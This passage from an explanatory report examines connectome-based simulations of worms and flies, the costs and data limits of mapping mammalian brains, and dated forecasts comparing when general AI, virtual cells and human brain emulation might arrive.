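Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When a neuron that sends it signals fires, g jumps up by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, or down by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52.

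Under these equations, one incoming spike makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 excitatory synapses. If the sender fires 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough, because the effects of successive spikes add up. Shiu and colleagues were free to choose only the 0.275 and took the other numbers from earlier studies.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire every time. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

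In a larger test, researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92, or 87%. The model's more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 types that triggered the response, with only one false positive.

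The model also made some predictions that would have been hard to guess. One group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to low levels of salt, reduced feeding in the model, and then did the same in real flies. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and an experiment confirmed this.

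Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the large screen, where most answers were "no", the figure was 84%. Neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The model therefore missed a neuron that may promote feeding by silencing an inhibitor. It also mispredicted a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

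The fly results are compatible with the poor results for the worm. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked which neurons would become active along short paths from the senses to the muscles, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons. Most worm neurons also send graded signals instead of spikes, and neuropeptides may reach more of the brain in such a small animal. A wiring diagram seems to be enough to answer some questions about a fly, but Shiu and colleagues did not expect their model to predict exact firing rates. The model also leaves out hunger and learning.

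### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less, calling the work "an integration effort" that joins existing models of the brain and body.

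The brain is mainly the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical model with 87 joints. They exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain and turns their activity into simple instructions, such as "turn" or "groom".
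4. Controllers that have learned to imitate real flies move the body, which changes what it senses.

A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses a handful of them and set by hand how strongly each affects movement. A separate model of the fly's visual system supplies activity to the simulated brain, but Eon describes this as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

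Critics focused on the controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that controllers that can already make a body walk can turn almost any signal into realistic behaviour. The video therefore cannot show whether the brain model is producing the right commands. Carboncopies would compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

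Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body and trained a network between them to move the legs, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectome models, as saying that a random network connected in this way might also produce a walking fly.

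The comparison is inexact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, but Eon's account describes imitation learning and connections set by hand. The wiring probably affects when the fly eats, because shuffling it stopped MN9 from firing in the original brain model. It contributes much less to the walking that makes the video look so lifelike. Eon could find out how much the brain contributes by repeating the whole demonstration with shuffled wiring.

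Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say that this is "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Under the definitions used here, it is a coarse simulation of part of a fly. The brain model imitates some of the causal processes in a real fly, but the controllers replace the nerve cord, which directs much of the fly's walking.

### Mouse and human brains

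Researchers do not yet have a complete wiring diagram of any mammal's brain. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses that software found. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its 16,000 or so cells.

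A complete map depends on the cost per neuron, which has fallen to about $100 for zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Those budgets allow about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.20 per human neuron.

The summary shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030. That would be a hundredfold fall in about five years, when the last one took nearly four decades. It could happen, because recent software makes at least ten times fewer of the most important tracing errors, and people's time is a large part of the cost. Software has also compressed brain images up to 128-fold. If it did as well on a whole mouse brain, the exabyte of images would shrink to about eight petabytes. But mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a zebrafish larva, so the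 cost might rise before it falls.

Recording activity is harder still, because the animal has to be alive, whereas researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain slice by slice. In a mouse, they can record about a million neurons at once, a little over 1% of its brain. Imaging with light can show single neurons only to a depth of about three-quarters of a millimetre, so it can't reach most of the brain. Electrodes go deeper but record at most a few thousand neurons. In people, doctors can record single neurons only in tiny areas, usually during treatment for an illness.

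The computing requirements look modest by comparison. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory, which is 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest current processors, has 288 gigabytes, so holding the model would take four to seven of them. The processors would have to exchange data constantly about which neurons had fired, so the speed of the links between them becomes a limit.

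At the same memory per neuron, simulating a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or about 4,500 to 9,000 of these processors. Human neurons probably need more memory each, but AI companies already run far larger clusters. Researchers have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and no human connectome, so they tested the computers rather than the accuracy of a brain model.

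### Why the report blames data

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The data fall short in three ways. Researchers have very rarely recorded a brain's activity and then mapped the same brain, so modellers have to combine data from different animals. Most maps don't show which receptors and ion channels each neuron has. And researchers often can't tell what causes what by observing a brain without disturbing it. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both.

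The worm results support this conclusion. Measured responses predicted the worm's activity better than a simulation built from its wiring did, and a faster computer would not have changed that result. The people drawing the conclusion have an interest in it, because they want funders to pay for more data. OpenWorm also has software tasks that nobody is assigned to, which suggests that more than data is missing.

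Data collection has improved about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, going from a million mouse neurons to all 70 million would take about 26 years, and limits on how far light can travel may stop progress sooner. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and use those rules to fill in what they can't record in larger ones. The plan is reasonable, but it requires the rules to carry over from a fly to a mouse, and the cell models in the last section had trouble carrying results from one human cell line to another.

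In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding propose to start by measuring the worm completely. They would stimulate neurons in a living worm while recording all the others. They would then preserve the same worm, swell its tissue with a water-absorbing gel so that an ordinary microscope can show finer detail, and map its wiring and molecules. Repeating this in many worms would show how differences in molecules lead to differences in activity.

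They want to build models that predict a neuron's behavior from its molecules, and models that predict the nervous system's behavior from its neurons. To test them, researchers could remove an ion channel from the model, remove the gene for it from a real worm, and see whether the two changed in the same way. This is a much stricter test than producing a worm that crawls, because nobody would have fitted the model to the altered worm.

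Even 302 neurons require a large number of experiments. At one stimulation every 30 seconds, activating each neuron once takes two and a half hours, and Randi and colleagues recorded each worm for 40 minutes at most. Neurons can also have different effects together than separately, and activating each of the 45,451 pairs once would take about 16 days without a break, roughly as long as a worm lives. Researchers would have to spread the work over many worms, whose synapses differ. They might also find that only a small share of the pairs matters.

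*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a complete worm project would cost $10 million or more, and that one for an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fly, would cost in the low hundreds of millions. For comparison, Biohub and its partners have announced $1.8 billion for cell data.

### What the rest of the body adds

A brain model needs a body for its senses and movements, but a whole organism also has to digest food, grow, repair itself and fight infection. These processes affect behaviour too. A worm stops moving for a long time after a large meal, and it falls into a sleep-like state when starving or under stress. A worm that has eaten harmful bacteria learns to avoid their smell. A fly that has just eaten responds to sugar differently from a hungry one.

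The table compares how much of this the main models include. For contrast, it also includes the 2026 simulation of the minimal bacterium, which has no neurons.

| Model | Neurons | Body | Does the body affect the neurons? | Metabolism and growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm, current version | 302 | soft body with 95 muscles | no | no |
| BAAIWorm | 136 | soft body with muscles | yes | no |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly | about 127,400 | none | – | no |
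| Eon's fly | about 140,000 | 87 joints | yes | no |
| JCVI-syn3A | – | one cell | – | yes |

None of the animal models includes a working gut or an immune system, and their neurons don't need energy to fire. The bacterium is the only organism in the table whose model connects what it eats to whether it survives. Some of the simulated bacteria in the 2022 study starved.

Growth is especially hard to add because it changes the model while it is running. A worm develops from a single cell into an adult in about three days, adding neurons and synapses as it grows. Biologists have mapped its nervous system at five stages of development, and modellers could check a simulation against those maps. But three days is about 17 million times as long as OpenWorm's 15-millisecond demonstration, and a program that calculates the forces on 100,000 particles at every step cannot practically run for that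 long. Modellers would need a separate model of growth that works on a slower timescale and periodically updates the neurons and muscles.

Whole-cell modellers already do something like this when they pass results between their programs for metabolism and DNA. In an animal, they would have to do it for hundreds of cells that also push on each other and send each other signals. Judging by the earlier estimates for a human body, modelling every cell in as much detail as JCVI-syn3A would take a great deal of computing power, so most cells would need much simpler models. Nobody yet knows how simple they could be. OpenWorm plans to add organs one at a time and check each against a behaviour that biologists can measure, such as throat pumping or egg laying. Even if it finishes all 959 cells, it will simulate only the adult worm, not its development.

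## Forecasts for both goals and how earlier ones fared

The table lists dated forecasts of general AI, of organism simulation, or of large steps towards them. Markram's claim comes from Scientific American, Dalrymple's from Asterisk, and Sandberg's median from *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. McDowell (2026) reports the protein forecast as Hassabis's recollection of the mood at the time. The essay forecast comes from the first AI Impacts survey. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecast for MATH, a set of competition problems, from professionals.

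| Made in | By | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | machines can do any work a person can do within 20 years | too early |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | people will largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation | too early |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | human-level AI by 2029 | open |
| 2009 | Henry Markram | his team can build a human brain in ten years | too early |
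| 2010 | Kurzweil | people will understand the brain's basic principles within two decades | open |
| 2011 | David Dalrymple | the worm will almost certainly not be an open problem in 2020 | too early |
| 2014 | Anders Sandberg | 50% chance of the technology for brain emulation by 2064 | open |
| 2016 | Hanson | brain emulation within perhaps a century, and before ordinary human-level AI | open, but the order looks unlikely |
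| 2016 | surveyed AI researchers | AI writes good high-school essays by 2026 | too late by about three years |
| about 2016 | most people, as Hassabis recalls | protein structure prediction is at least 10 to 20 years away | too late: AlphaFold 2 did it in 2020 |
| 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters | a best score of 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | too late: the best score was 50.3% |
| 2026 | OpenWorm | reliable software and automatic checks by June 2026 | apparently missed |

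Forecasts from the 1960s predicted general AI far too early, while recent forecasts have often predicted particular AI abilities too late. Every forecast of simulated brains and animals that could be checked was too early. These forecasts are not a random sample, since people remember bold forecasts better than dull ones.

In 2009 Markram told an audience that "we can do it in 10 years", referring to simulating a human brain. He harshly criticized other people's models, and described IBM's cat-sized simulation as "light years away from a cat brain". In 2013 he won about 1 billion euros from the European Union for the Human Brain Project. Asterisk reports that many people thought the proposal unrealistic even then, and that the project fell short of its ambitious but vague goals. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

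Dalrymple's plan at MIT was more specific. He wanted to switch neurons in living worms on and off with light, many thousands of times, and work out from the responses how the nervous system behaves. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. The forecast failed partly because he, the person best placed to make it come true, gave up the project in 2012. Others have since used light in much the way he proposed, but the problem is still open.

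Both of Kurzweil's forecasts are due around 2030, and he linked them because he expected AI builders to learn from the reverse-engineered brain. He also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing Test by 2029. The judges will interview each candidate for two hours, a much harder test than the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 usually passed for human. Kurzweil could easily be right about AI and wrong about the brain, since the language models that now look likely to win him the bet were developed with little use of brain maps.

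The protein forecast is the only biological entry that was too pessimistic. Hassabis is recalling other people's views of a problem he later solved, so he may be overstating the 10 to 20 years. But he gives a sensible reason for their doubts, which is that the archive of measured structures was small for machine learning and most people expected to have to wait for more data and better algorithms.

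### Current forecasts of general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions). Metaculus is a website that lets anyone submit forecasts and combines them. The table gives each group's latest available figure.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
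| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | one system that passes a fairly easy Turing Test, does well on a language test and school mathematics, and learns an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | a system with human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | one system that passes a two-hour Turing Test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
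| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | December 2024 | machines that do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |
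| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | December 2024 | machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Apart from Hassabis's range, these are medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), need some care. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 without that assumption is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

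The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one, a shift of 18 years in under three years. The median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2098 over the same period. Forecasts that change this fast probably aren't very precise, though every change has been toward an earlier date.

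The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, relies more on trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR put that length at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. Seven more doublings would bring it to about 2,000 hours, a working year, between the summer and late autumn of 2028. This is an extrapolation, not the project's date for AGI. The tasks are mostly about software, so a system could complete year-long programming projects and still fail at many other kinds of office work.

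Hassabis has given more dates than most people:

| When | What he said about AGI | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years away | 2028–2030 |
| July 2025 | a 50% chance within five years | by 2030 |
| April 2026 | "like 2030 or something" | about 2030 |
| June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years away | late 2028 to late 2029 |

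The dates come, in order, from Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*; Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*; Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*; McDowell; and Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal profile. Exame reports that Hassabis shortened his forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, but much of that change reflects the time that passed between the two forecasts. The midpoint of the earlier range, counted from January 2025, is January 2029, and the midpoint of the later one, counted from October 2026, is April 2029. His forecast has held steady for almost two years, which is true of few people's AGI forecasts.

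His standard is also higher than most. In July 2025 he proposed testing a system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving it to a few hundred leading experts for a month or two. The system would count as general AI if none of them found an obvious flaw. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave about even odds that larger versions of existing methods would be enough.

### Current forecasts of cells and brains

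In February 2025, Hassabis also said that a project to build a virtual cell might succeed within five years, or by early 2030, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Inside Google DeepMind’s Bold Vision for ‘Virtual Cell’*. He says the idea is about 25 years old. He has discussed it since the 1990s with the biologist Paul Nurse, who won a Nobel Prize for work on yeast, the cell Hassabis wants to model first. He hopes a model could treat whole proteins as its smallest parts and ignore their atoms. He expects to need several linked models, because some processes in a cell are far faster than others.

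In June, Hassabis and Nurse talked about those decades of discussion in the Royal Society's *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026). Nurse said, "We haven't got very far, but we will do soon."

Biohub has a similar timetable. It launched its data programme in April as a five-year initiative (Biohub, 2026). By October, it was aiming to have accurate predictive models of cell behaviour in about five years, or around late 2031, according to Infobae's *Google, Meta e Isomorphic Labs invierten 300 millones de dólares* (2026). It also promises a first large, standardised dataset within a year, so outsiders can check by late 2027 whether the work is on schedule. The five-year aim is slightly at odds with the view of Rives, Biohub's head of science, that working virtual cells are many years away.

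For brains, the most careful date is still Sandberg's. He was a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, and his later probabilistic model combined uncertainty about scanning, neuroscience and computing power. A rough example shows why an approach like this tends to give late dates. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists four technologies that emulation requires: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and its surroundings. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2063 and they develop independently. The chance that all four are ready is

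0.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.06

For an even chance of emulation by then, each of the four technologies would need a probability of about 84%. The technologies aren't fully independent, because better AI would help with both tracing neurons and fitting models. If all four depended entirely on the same breakthrough, the chance of having them all would be 50%, the same as for any one of them. So a forecast of brain emulation, such as the one Sandberg made in 2014, depends heavily on how much the forecaster expects AI to speed up the work.

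Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, are more optimistic. In *Before what year will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded*, they put the chance at 34% by 2040 and 52% by 2050. That market has only a handful of traders, so its prices are closer to a few people's opinions than to a consensus. In *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, traders put the chance at 80%, but that market pays out only if more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that the person's identity survived, so even an emulation that works perfectly might not count.

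No forecast for the mouse is as direct as this. If progress continued at its past rate, researchers would be able to record every neuron in a mouse's brain at once in about 2051, but they would still have to build the model afterwards.

There are hardly any dated forecasts for simulating a whole human body. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) reported in August that researchers "aren't close to building a virtual human". By the rough estimate given earlier, simulating one day of a body in as much detail as the simulation of the minimal bacterium would take as much computation as 30 trillion training runs of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. If the computing power a project could afford doubled every two years, closing that gap would take 90 years, or 45 doublings. A coarser model would need far less computation, so a dated forecast would have to specify the level of detail.

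### Which comes first

Which comes first depends on what is being simulated. The next table subtracts a date for general AI from a date for each simulation, so a minus sign means the simulation comes first. It uses two dates for general AI, 2032 from the harder Metaculus question and 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, because the choice of date greatly affects the results.

| Target | Date | Basis | Years from 2032 | Years from 2050 |
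|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal bacterium, one cell cycle | 2026 | already done | −6 | −24 |
| Virtual cell | 2030 | Hassabis, February 2025 | −2 | −20 |
| Accurate predictions of cell behaviour | 2031 | Biohub's aim, October 2026 | −1 | −19 |
| Recording a whole mouse brain | 2051 | past rate of progress | +19 | +1 |
| Human brain emulation | 2064 | Sandberg's median | +32 | +14 |
| Whole human body | – | – | – | – |

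One can already say that simulation came first if the goal is a bacterium, but if it is a human brain, general AI comes first on either date for general AI. For a virtual cell, the order depends on the forecaster. Hassabis, one of the few people to have dated both goals, forecasts general AI in about 2029 and a virtual cell by early 2030, a gap well within his uncertainty about either.

Hanson also forecast both, but unlike most people he put brain emulation first. In a 2024 essay, Amodei supposed that very capable AI could arrive as early as 2026, and that putting a human brain into software would probably take more than 5 to 10 years longer. On that schedule, emulation would come in the 2030s at the earliest.

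Metaculus has asked directly which comes first. These are the answers to its questions, and to a related one about what would happen after AGI:

| Question | Date of figures | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will brain emulation be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | December 2024 | 429 | 1.5% |
| Will Hanson win his bet that emulations come before other AGI? | October 2024 | 71 | 3% |
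| Will mind uploading happen before AGI? | November 2025 | 89 | 1% |
| Will human mind uploading have happened five years after AGI? | November 2025 | 76 | 1% |

The first figure comes from the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*. Matthew Barnett, who made the bet with Hanson, posted it on Metaculus himself as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. The last question is *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* by will_aldred (2024), and the uploading question above it appears on the same page.

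These four forecasts are the most direct evidence on which goal will be reached first. They agree closely, but they are not independent, because many of the same people probably answered more than one. The rules of Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* also favor AI slightly. An emulation has to be functioning, lasting and sane, while its rival has to match people on "most or all" core cognitive abilities, so matching most of them is enough. If neither exists by 2060, the question has no answer. The 1.5% is therefore the chance that emulation comes first if either arrives before 2060, and it leaves out the slow futures in which Hanson thought emulation would have its best chance.

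The 1% figure for five years after AGI is perhaps the most surprising. Forecasters on the same site gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available within five years of AGI, so they expect AI to transform biology quickly, but not to copy a person that soon. This fits Amodei's view but conflicts with the Manifold market. If general AI arrives around 2032, a 1% chance five years later is hard to square with a 34% chance of uploading by 2040.

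### Why the dates are hard to compare

TIME's *Why AI Companies Are Racing to Build a Virtual Human Cell* points out that people use "virtual cell" to mean different things. Graham Johnson of the Allen Institute, whose colleagues snickered when he imagined a complete cell model more than 15 years ago, wants one that people can see and explore. Others want a program that answers questions. Eric Xing told Axios in August 2026 that GenBio AI would soon release "the world's first implementation of the virtual cell", and the company released its model that month. By Xing's definition, a virtual cell already exists, while Biohub expects to need about five more years. The dates differ mostly because the two groups define the term differently.

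General AI has the same problem, but its forecasters usually write down what would count as success. A Metaculus question, for example, has several paragraphs of rules. Hassabis forecast a virtual cell in five years but gave no test for when it would be good enough, so in 2030 he and his critics could disagree about whether he was right.

The biological questions also have far fewer forecasters. About 1,900 people had answered Metaculus's harder question on general AI by July 2026. The largest emulation question had 429 forecasters, and the smaller ones had fewer than 100. A few traders can accidentally move a small market a long way, although a larger crowd isn't always right.

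Many of the people who forecast early dates benefit from them. Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026 and still runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion this year. Biohub and GenBio AI also have money at stake, and Biohub's commercial funders will be able to use its data a year before everyone else. Such interests apply to forecasts for both goals, so they don't clearly favour either, but there are independent estimates for general AI and almost none for cells. Metaculus's forecasters have less to gain from early dates, but also less reason to think hard about a question that may not be resolved until 2060.

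Forecasts of one goal often assume something about the other, and this is the hardest problem to correct. Forecasters who expect AI to do most of the research give much earlier dates for a simulated brain. One Manifold market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, is meant to separate the two goals. It gives 38%, again with very few traders. One commenter there, who has published on brain emulation, wrote that they used to be a lot more optimistic about emulation arriving before AI, and recommended an essay by Byrnes for the reasons.
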